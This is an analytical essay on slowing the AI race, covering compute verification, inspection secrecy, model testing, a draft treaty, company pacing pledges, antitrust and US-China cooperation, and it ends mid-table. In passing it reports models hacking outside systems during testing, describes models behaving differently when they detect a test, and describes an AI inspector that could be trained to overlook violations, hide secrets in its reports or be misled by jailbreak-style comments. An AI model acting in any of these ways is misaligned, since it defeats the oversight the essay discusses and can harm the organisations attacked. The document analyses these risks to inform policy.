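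Developers of these tools must also choose what to check first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in systems that confirm only that chips are running permitted models. Such systems would be enough to verify a complete pause on training. Checking that a training run stays within a limit is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui does not object to developing inference-only systems first, but warns against putting all effort into them. The choice matters for a race because governments are more likely to accept a limit than a complete stop, but the tools for checking a limit may be ready later.

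### Inspection and secrecy

Even perfect inspection tools might reveal too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why states keep building weapons when an agreement to build fewer would save them all money. They concluded that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger the state. They found this trade-off in the Cold War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had reason to worry that inspections would endanger it. American and British aircraft bombed some of Saddam Hussein's security services' sites in December 1998, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

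The problem can block an agreement that both sides want. Let t be the chance that inspectors catch a cheater, who gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does. Cheating does not pay if

tL ≥ (1 − t)G, or t ≥ G/(G + L).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 40 if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if it is caught. Inspectors then have to catch at least 80 percent of cheats to deter it. More thorough inspections also expose more of an honest state's secrets. If that state gains 10 from the agreement and loses 20t in exposed secrets, where t is the share of cheats that inspectors catch, it will not accept inspections that catch more than 50 percent, so there is no deal. The parties could close the gap by exposing fewer secrets. If the honest state lost 12t instead, it would accept inspections that caught up to 83 percent. The parties could also punish cheating more severely.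 If a caught cheater lost 40 instead of 10, catching 50 percent would be enough.

An inspector with full access to an AI company would learn its model's weights and how the company trained it. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in four months without that information, so a rival that had it might need only weeks. The inspector would also learn where the chips and their power supply were, which could help a government plan sabotage.

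Privacy-preserving methods try to reveal whether somebody has broken a rule and nothing else. As Lawfare explains, one side can run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. Harack and colleagues describe how two governments might do this for a data centre:

1. As the chips work, the system computes a short fingerprint of each piece of code and data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint, but any change to the data would produce a different one. Cryptographers call this a commitment.
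2. The owner later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and that neither can read from.
3. The neutral centre checks the data against the fingerprints. If they match, it has the real records and not a cleaned-up version.
4. It runs the inspectors' tests on the data, including tests that the owner has never seen, and sends out only the results.

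Some of this checking is already possible. Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the machine's operator while it is in use and can show which code ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this good enough for low-sensitivity computations on a limited scale. For the most sensitive ones, it expects that governments will need to invest seriously in data centre security. MIRI likewise doubts that existing chips would withstand a determined state.

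Certifying the security of a neutral data centre is also much harder now than it was in July 2025. The centre would hold two rivals' most valuable secrets, and both governments would have models at least as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.

These checks have weaknesses even without hacking. A fingerprint proves that the owner has not altered a record, but it can't reveal chips that never produced a record, so physical inspections are still necessary. Inspectors could also design tests that extract secrets while appearing to check compliance. Even honest yes-or-no answers give information away, because 20 of them can distinguish about a million possibilities. The parties would therefore need to examine one another's test code, or have someone they trust examine it, and limit how many questions each could ask.

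Arms inspectors have done a crude version of this before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk could X-ray sealed canisters to check for banned missiles without taking apart the permitted ones inside. Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with making that treaty possible. Militaries would probably want further protection for their own AI. Harack and colleagues also suggest studying data centres built into containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location.

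Some Chinese writers want similar tools. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model a company ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong points out that cryptography can prove these facts without revealing the model's weights or data.

### Testing the models

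A simple limit on compute does not require anyone to test a model. But an agreement might let developers exceed the limit if they could show that the resulting model was safe, which would require tests good enough for a rival to trust.

Inspectors first have to know that they are testing the right model, since a developer could submit a weaker one. If the model's weights and code have the same fingerprint in the test as in everyday use, the developer has not switched them. This check does not catch a model that detects a test and behaves better or worse than it otherwise would.

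The tests are a bigger problem. MIRI writes that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Taylor (2026) makes the same complaint in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. He set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. He points to incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outside systems while their developers were testing them. These tests revealed something about the models, but the developers did not expect the results or contain them.

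Tests can miss rare dangerous behaviour. If a model completes 3,000 realistic tasks without doing anything dangerous, the true rate of dangerous actions could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would see about 1,000 dangerous actions daily. Inspectors can run more tests, but these still won't cover situations that nobody thought to include. For now, this favours crude limits on compute, because two hostile governments can more easily agree on how many chips a building contains than on whether a model is safe.

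AI could do some of the inspecting. MIRI suggests that models could classify a data centre's work or conduct evaluations without leaking sensitive data. Human inspectors would remember what they read of a rival's code, but a model could read it inside a sealed computer and report only whether it found a violation, and the operators could then erase the model's memory. A model could also read far more logs than people can.

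But both sides would have to trust the inspecting model. The government that trained it might have trained it to overlook certain violations or to hide secrets in its reports. The developer under inspection might write code or comments that mislead it, much as users jailbreak chatbots. Each side could bring its own model and compare the results, but people would still have to settle any disagreement. AI seems more useful for deciding where human inspectors should look than for making findings that lead directly to sanctions.

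### Responding to a breach

Inspectors will raise false alarms, and how a government responds to them affects whether the agreement makes escalation less likely. Suppose one of 1,000 data centres is cheating, and an outside monitor flags a cheating site 90 percent of the time and an honest one 1 percent of the time. The monitor will flag about ten honest sites, so a flagged site has only about an 8 percent chance of being the cheater. If an independent check with the same error rates also flags the site, the chance rises to 89 percent. A sensible government would therefore investigate further after a first alarm. Sanctions at that stage would usually punish an honest site, and sabotage could start a war over a false alarm.

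Checks also need to be fast. If a check detects a 90-day training run four months after it starts, the run has been over for a month and the model may exist in several copies. Governments may want results delayed because old information is less useful to an attacker, so the parties have to balance protecting secrets against leaving enough time to react. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes legal protection for whistleblowers among its main methods. An employee could report a forbidden run before it begins, which may be more valuable than having a monitor detect it halfway through.

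Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, let states disrupt the project by other means. Such disruption resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, except that the parties would have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation and would have evidence to show each other. Still, the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most, are also the hardest to punish. If either openly broke its promise, sanctions would cost everyone a great deal, and an attack would risk nuclear war.

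### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues judged several kinds of agreement by what states could verify in July 2025 and what they would be able to verify after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
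| Pooling resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

In 2025, states could not verify compliance with the agreements that would do most to slow a race. The difficulty of verifying limits on weapons is especially discouraging for anyone who fears that more reliable weapons might encourage risk-taking. Weapons move around, their software can change in minutes, and no army wants a rival to examine its weapons.

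The five years begin only when the effort does, and progress so far has been modest. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, repeated computation, sensors and mathematical proofs. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concluded in December that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

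Two governments that were frightened enough could already verify a very strict agreement to shut down data centres, because it is easy to tell when a data centre has no power. They lack the means to verify a moderate agreement, which would let companies serve customers and perhaps train smaller models. Better tools would make the moderate version possible, so governments would have to give up less to reach an agreement.

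The most significant recent design comes from researchers in both countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, published on 24 November 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based (inspections and audits), proof-based (cryptographic evidence) and infrastructure-based (monitors on chips and networks). Combining them makes sense because they fail in different ways. For example, bribing an inspector would not break the cryptography, and a whistleblower could still report a violation if a chip were flawed.

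Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop the equipment in a way that both trust. Trust may matter as much as the engineering, since a monitor built entirely in California would look to Beijing like an American spying device, however well it worked. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and joint development would fit into that dialogue.

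### What a strict limit would require

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, all of whom work at MIRI, shows how far verification would have to go to prevent superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the example. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted.

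At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a run at the upper limit would take about 320 chips 90 days and draw less than half a megawatt. Many office buildings could supply that much power. The treaty would therefore prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would take 18 days to pass the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. To enforce the rule, intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips through sales records, power use, tips and surprise inspections. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the monitored sites.

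Under the proposed limit, developers could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on the same scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they expect that the halt could last for decades.

Over such a period, improving methods would make any limit on chips ineffective. If methods kept improving threefold a year, then in about seven years 16 chips could match today's 10^26 run in 90 days. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade verification. Slowing the improvement to 1.5-fold a year would extend the seven years to about nineteen. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no way to avoid it when capability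 comes from both chips and methods.

Limits on research are the hardest part to verify because research needs little equipment. The proposal relies on the fact that few people have the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. If inspectors found an unpublished method, it would be evidence of secret research.

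Advances in AI have weakened that plan since it appeared in November 2025. Agents like those in Anthropic's experiments can now do some research cheaply and on their own. A covert project could run permitted models on permitted chips and have them look for better methods, leaving inspectors very few human researchers to interview. Checking that the chips do only inference would not expose the project. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would be more invasive. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement is already under way, AI may have reached that point.

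The cheater would still need chips to turn a discovery into a powerful model, so the two kinds of limit support each other for some years. But a country could also leave the treaty openly. If its chips were still intact, the Inner Mongolian data centre could then finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 36 days. Scher and colleagues consider dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies instead on quick detection and a firm response.

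They also admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. They think a race would be worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument is strong if superintelligence is close and a treaty would stop it. If superintelligence is decades away, citizens would live under the surveillance all that time to guard against a danger that had not yet arrived.

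A shorter, looser agreement would be much easier to verify. If the aim is to gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work, and progress continues at its usual rate, a cheater at the end of that period would still need about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts for the equivalent of a 10^26 run. Inspectors would have to monitor medium-sized data centres but not every room with 16 chips, and no government would need to ban research. The limit would gradually become less effective, and a sudden improvement in methods could make it ineffective early. But existing inspectors and satellites could check compliance while engineers worked on the equipment for a longer agreement.

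## Companies slowing down together

A treaty would take years to negotiate, and engineers have not finished the equipment needed to verify a moderate one. The leading AI companies could in principle start slowing down this month, since there are few of them, most answer to the same government, and several of their heads now say they want to slow down. They have barely begun, mainly because each would be at a disadvantage if it went first.

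### Slowing down alone

Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but did not release it then, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Holding Claude back did not ruin Anthropic, but it delayed the race by a few months at most.

Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each have a 5 percent chance per month of reaching a dangerous capability. On average, the first gets there in 6.7 months. If one company halves its pace, the average rises to 8 months, and that company's chance of being first falls from 33 to 20 percent. If all three halve their pace, the average rises to 13.3 months, and each company's chance of being first stays at 33 percent. Slowing down together therefore gains five times as much time as one company slowing down alone.

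A short delay may hurt a company less than it fears. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would also limit its use of new models in research. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. But they had dipped below their initial price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Investors could also expect the company to keep its place after such a short delay, and they would have less reason to expect that after a delay of a year.

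A safety incident can also lead a company to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company paused training in July after its agents broke into other companies' systems, and that the industry "may have to pace" development while society adapts (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The same incident later prompted Amodei's September essay.

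To slow down for longer, several companies would need a limit that applied to all of them and proof that the others were keeping to it. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner." An agreement between the companies would also have to be legal.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Company promises about safety have long depended on what competitors do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusually generous promise to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Later promises instead allow companies to do less on safety because of their rivals.

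OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the safeguards a model needs, depending on how much it could contribute to harms such as a biological attack. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

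There is some logic to relaxing safeguards when a rival's are weaker, since withholding dangerous help from one model prevents less harm if anyone can already get it from another. But requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's does little to prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI normally required an 8, and a rival released a model with a 3. OpenAI could go down to anything above 3 if it judged that the overall risk would barely change. A second careful company with the same clause could follow, and both might end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than the careless company's.

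Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was much stricter. The company promised to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures, and foresaw loosening this promise only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly. A note in the October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection.

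The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still expects to delay development if it is leading the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. The third version also separates what Anthropic will do alone, such as publishing regular risk reports, from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

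This probably describes more accurately how the company would have behaved anyway. But the new condition largely excludes situations where rivals are close, which is when a promise to pause is most valuable because a developer is most tempted to skip safety work.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish frameworks of this kind and follow them. The law penalizes developers that break their frameworks, but they still write the frameworks themselves and can weaken them if they publish the changes and explain why.

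### Antitrust law

A joint slowdown by AI companies looks like an agreement among competitors to restrict output, and such agreements usually break American antitrust law. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in themselves, without considering whether they did any good. They judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

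Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's code of ethics that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying competition was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

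Lawfare argues that mere uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from working together on safety. Congress could create a safe harbour for such cooperation. Without waiting for Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance saying that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. That would help companies share a method for catching jailbreaks, for instance, but it would do less for a coordinated pause, which raises the most serious antitrust problem.

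A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals. Amodei accepts that, for this reason, some of the most useful kinds of coordination will need government support.

### What the 2026 proposals commit anyone to

Four initiatives dominated the debate in the second half of 2026. None of them is law.

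| Initiative | What it commits anyone to | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | OpenAI had endorsed the aim |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Anthropic, to admit embedded evaluators | METR was working inside Anthropic |
| White House accord, September | Six companies, to controls and audits, without penalties | The companies had agreed on dates |
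| Amodei's five principles, November | Anthropic, to try a 14-day wait | Anthropic had also delayed a pretraining run |

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. People who disagreed about when to slow down could therefore all sign the letter, which helps explain the number of signatures. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

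OpenAI's own statement was similarly cautious. According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company believes AI may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman also responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. In the same month, he postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". A private company has more freedom to disappoint investors for a few months, but OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them. OpenAI has supported pacing in principle, but it did not name a limit or a date in its July statement.

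Amodei's September plan began with evaluators inside each company, the only part Anthropic had the power to deliver. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then their governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. He did not insist on that order.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access. Pacing needs one because much of what it would limit happens inside companies. If a company promises not to use its newest model in research for two months, its customers can't tell whether it is keeping that promise, and satellite images wouldn't show it. An evaluator who can see how staff use the model, and talk to them, has a much better chance of finding out.

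Anthropic started giving this access to a team from METR in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and says they should own no shares in the company they assess.

METR's work soon showed how competition limits what an evaluator can tell the public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence,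 but readers could not check its reasoning.

The redactions may well have been justified. If the evidence would have helped rivals build stronger models, publishing it would have sped up the race. But those rivals are also the companies that most need convincing before they slow down. The companies could address this by giving the same evaluator access to their evidence and having it tell the others only whether each company was keeping to the limit. They would all need to trust the evaluator's judgement, and its staff would know the industry's most valuable secrets.

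Karpf doubts that the arrangement can work without the force of law. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If Anthropic pays them, they depend on it, and if they earn far less than its staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

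METR's openness about the redactions counts a little against this, since an auditor that mainly wanted to please its client would have kept quiet about them. The objection about authority is harder to answer because Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. A company is most likely to do that when an evaluator has found something serious.

### A waiting period for new models

In November Amodei proposed principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks each time they started training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they licensed, would test it. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve AI, and let the government block models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities.

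The speed limit is the newest idea. A company that builds a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The company could continue its research with older models in the meantime.

Such a wait has a larger effect when it recurs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new model doubles the speed of research, and that building its successor takes 12 months of work at the original speed. A company that has just finished the first model needs 6 months for the next, 3 for the one after and 1.5 for the one after that, or 10.5 in all. If it waits three months before using each new model, it works at the older model's speed for the first three months of each project. The three projects then take 7.5, 4.5 and 3 months, or 15 in all.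 Each wait adds only 1.5 months, because work continues during it, but together the three waits add 4.5 months.

The AI Futures Project's much more detailed model behaves similarly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the model's median estimates for a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027. Full automation of AI research would arrive about 2 months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day version, if it applied throughout the takeoff, would delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer.

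These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could release many modest improvements and claim that none of them qualified. Even if the wait did apply to every improvement, it would provide less than six months of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to use for safety work. The agency would have to make the wait much longer for it to provide a full year on its own.

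Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research than rely, as Amodei would, on the power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capability. He thinks disputes over which models to block are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A cap has the advantage that inspectors can check it by counting chips. However, it would also hold back research unrelated to dangerous capabilities, unless someone could tell the two kinds of research apart.

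### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should oversee all of this and make sure problems get fixed.

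Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled and credited the president's leadership. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team that reports only to such executives would not have helped much, but one that also reports to an independent board committee might have.

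The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is looser. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to have" their board committees meet by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

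Meeting every deadline will not slow the companies down. The accord could still make a later slowdown easier, because it puts auditors at six competing companies and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If the auditors were good enough, they could check a speed limit as well as a safety control. But a presidential accord doesn't change antitrust law, so discussing a joint slowdown at those meetings would be legally risky.

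### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier by arguing that being there lets the company make its competitors safer. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public judge the whole industry. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

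Recruitment gives companies a more selfish motive to adopt responsible practices. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

The spread of safety frameworks is some evidence for this. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, OpenAI did so three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to write their own. California then made such frameworks compulsory. But Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, because the British government had also asked companies for safety policies in 2023 and METR's founders had helped to develop the idea. Similarly, the White House accord called for outside evaluators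 about two weeks after Amodei had promised them. But the accord also followed security incidents at three of the six signatories, which may have persuaded the companies more than his example did.

But competitors can also copy the exceptions in each other's safety frameworks. As these frameworks spread, both OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs depend more on what rivals did. Anthropic's success also adds a strong competitor, and in game-theory models, more competitors generally make a race more dangerous. Amodei concedes "a real tension", since a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds everyone up.

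In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's strategy is a bad trade-off. He argues that it pushes rivals to race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, and he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy works from second place, though less powerfully. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision to join.

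The test for choosing what to develop first, which compares how much sooner a project brings about a safeguard and a danger, also applies to companies. The world is better off if Anthropic has brought good safety practices forward by a year and dangerous capabilities by three months, and worse off if those figures are reversed. Amodei's claim that the record "validates the overall strategy" depends on both figures, but nobody has estimated either. The recruitment story is plausible evidence about Anthropic's effect on safety practices, but not about its effect on dangerous capabilities.

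### Too short without China

Lifland mainly objects that an American slowdown can't last long enough. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, but the American lead over China is only months. In his November essay, Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small" and gives little space to international coordination. His September plan did include it, so the two sides differ mainly on how much companies can achieve without it.

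If the lead is three to eight months, as estimates suggest, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up less than half of it or exceed it. Chinese companies might also slow down somewhat, because they learn from American models and would have fewer advances to copy. That would lengthen the lead a little, but not to years.

Lifland and his colleagues propose that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race. If the talks failed, this plan would have the same limit as Amodei's, and the United States would already have lost part of its lead.

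Opponents of any slowdown argue that if the lead is so short, the United States should not give up any of it. Amodei replies that Washington has other ways to hold China back, so it can take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. Hardware controls are a better basis for a slowdown than a lead in models, which rivals can close much sooner. His reply is convincing for a wait of two or three months, but much less so for the years that Lifland wants.

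### Who should set the pace

Sacks made a different complaint in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which occurs when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies the argument to a June 2026 essay in which Amodei said the most powerful AI might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material. It argues that someone with so much money at stake deserves scepticism when he asks for aggressive regulation.

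The charge fits some of his proposals better than others. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and gives evaluators access, so a law requiring both would cost its rivals more than it cost Anthropic. Large companies can also spread the expense of audits over more revenue than small ones. But a waiting period would most hold back the company that had just built the strongest model, and would give the others time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for one.

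Karpf, who comes from the opposite political direction, thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worries, since they did not stop him from taking Anthropic public. He expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and its decision to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy in February is good evidence for that view. Karpf wants public authorities to set the rules. He endorses former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

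By November Amodei was asking for binding law as well. He wrote that complying with such a law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Karpf's objection to letting companies draft the rules still applies, and the bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress a few weeks earlier shows why it matters.

### A draft bill and a ban

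Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and federal law would override some state laws. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

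Amodei's November principles are stricter on all three points. They call for licensed evaluators and an administrative process for blocking models, and they treat federal law mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. Public criticism probably contributed to the change. But the principles appear in an essay, which is easier to revise than a statute, and they will matter only if a bill retains them.

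The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The government would not have to wait for evidence that a particular model was about to cause a catastrophe, whereas Anthropic's draft would let development continue unless the government could prove a danger.

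The ban avoids the weakest part of Anthropic's draft, which is the need to prove to a court that a catastrophe is imminent. By the time anyone can prove that, it may be too late to prevent the catastrophe. But a ban depends heavily on its definitions, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November that this one would criminalise AI that people already use. It would also stop American companies without stopping Chinese ones, so the objection that a domestic slowdown is too short applies more strongly to the ban than to a 90-day wait.

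Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. This is much closer to the position of Amodei, who also thinks no company should let AI build its own successors without human involvement. The two would still have to agree on how much help from AI is too much. Companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, and banning this would stop ordinary work. But if the law banned only the complete removal of humans, a company might be able to comply by keeping one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed.

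## Cooperation on safety between the United States and China

A long American slowdown in AI development would require China to slow down too, but the two governments have announced no common limit. They have begun to cooperate on safety in smaller ways that don't restrict what either can build.

### What rivals can share

A government that helps its rival make AI safer also protects itself, because a swarm of Chinese agents that escaped control could damage American networks as badly as Chinese ones. But the help may also make the rival stronger. Sharing a safety method pays if

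fall in the chance of a disaster × own loss from it > cost of making the rival stronger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's AI has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster that would do 100 units of harm to the country sharing a safety method, and that the method halves this chance. Sharing it then prevents 2 units of expected harm. If the rival responds by deploying 60 percent more AI, the chance rises to 3.2 percent and the benefit falls to 0.8 units. A misuse classifier would still be worth sharing if it strengthened the rival enough to do the country 0.5 units of harm. A training method that made the rival's models much more useful, as training from human feedback did, might do 5 units of harm, and the country would do better to keep it secret.

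*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of cooperation. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, or give a partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw. It could also expose secrets from other fields, such as the weak points of a power grid. The paper assesses four areas of research against these risks.

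| Area | Example | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
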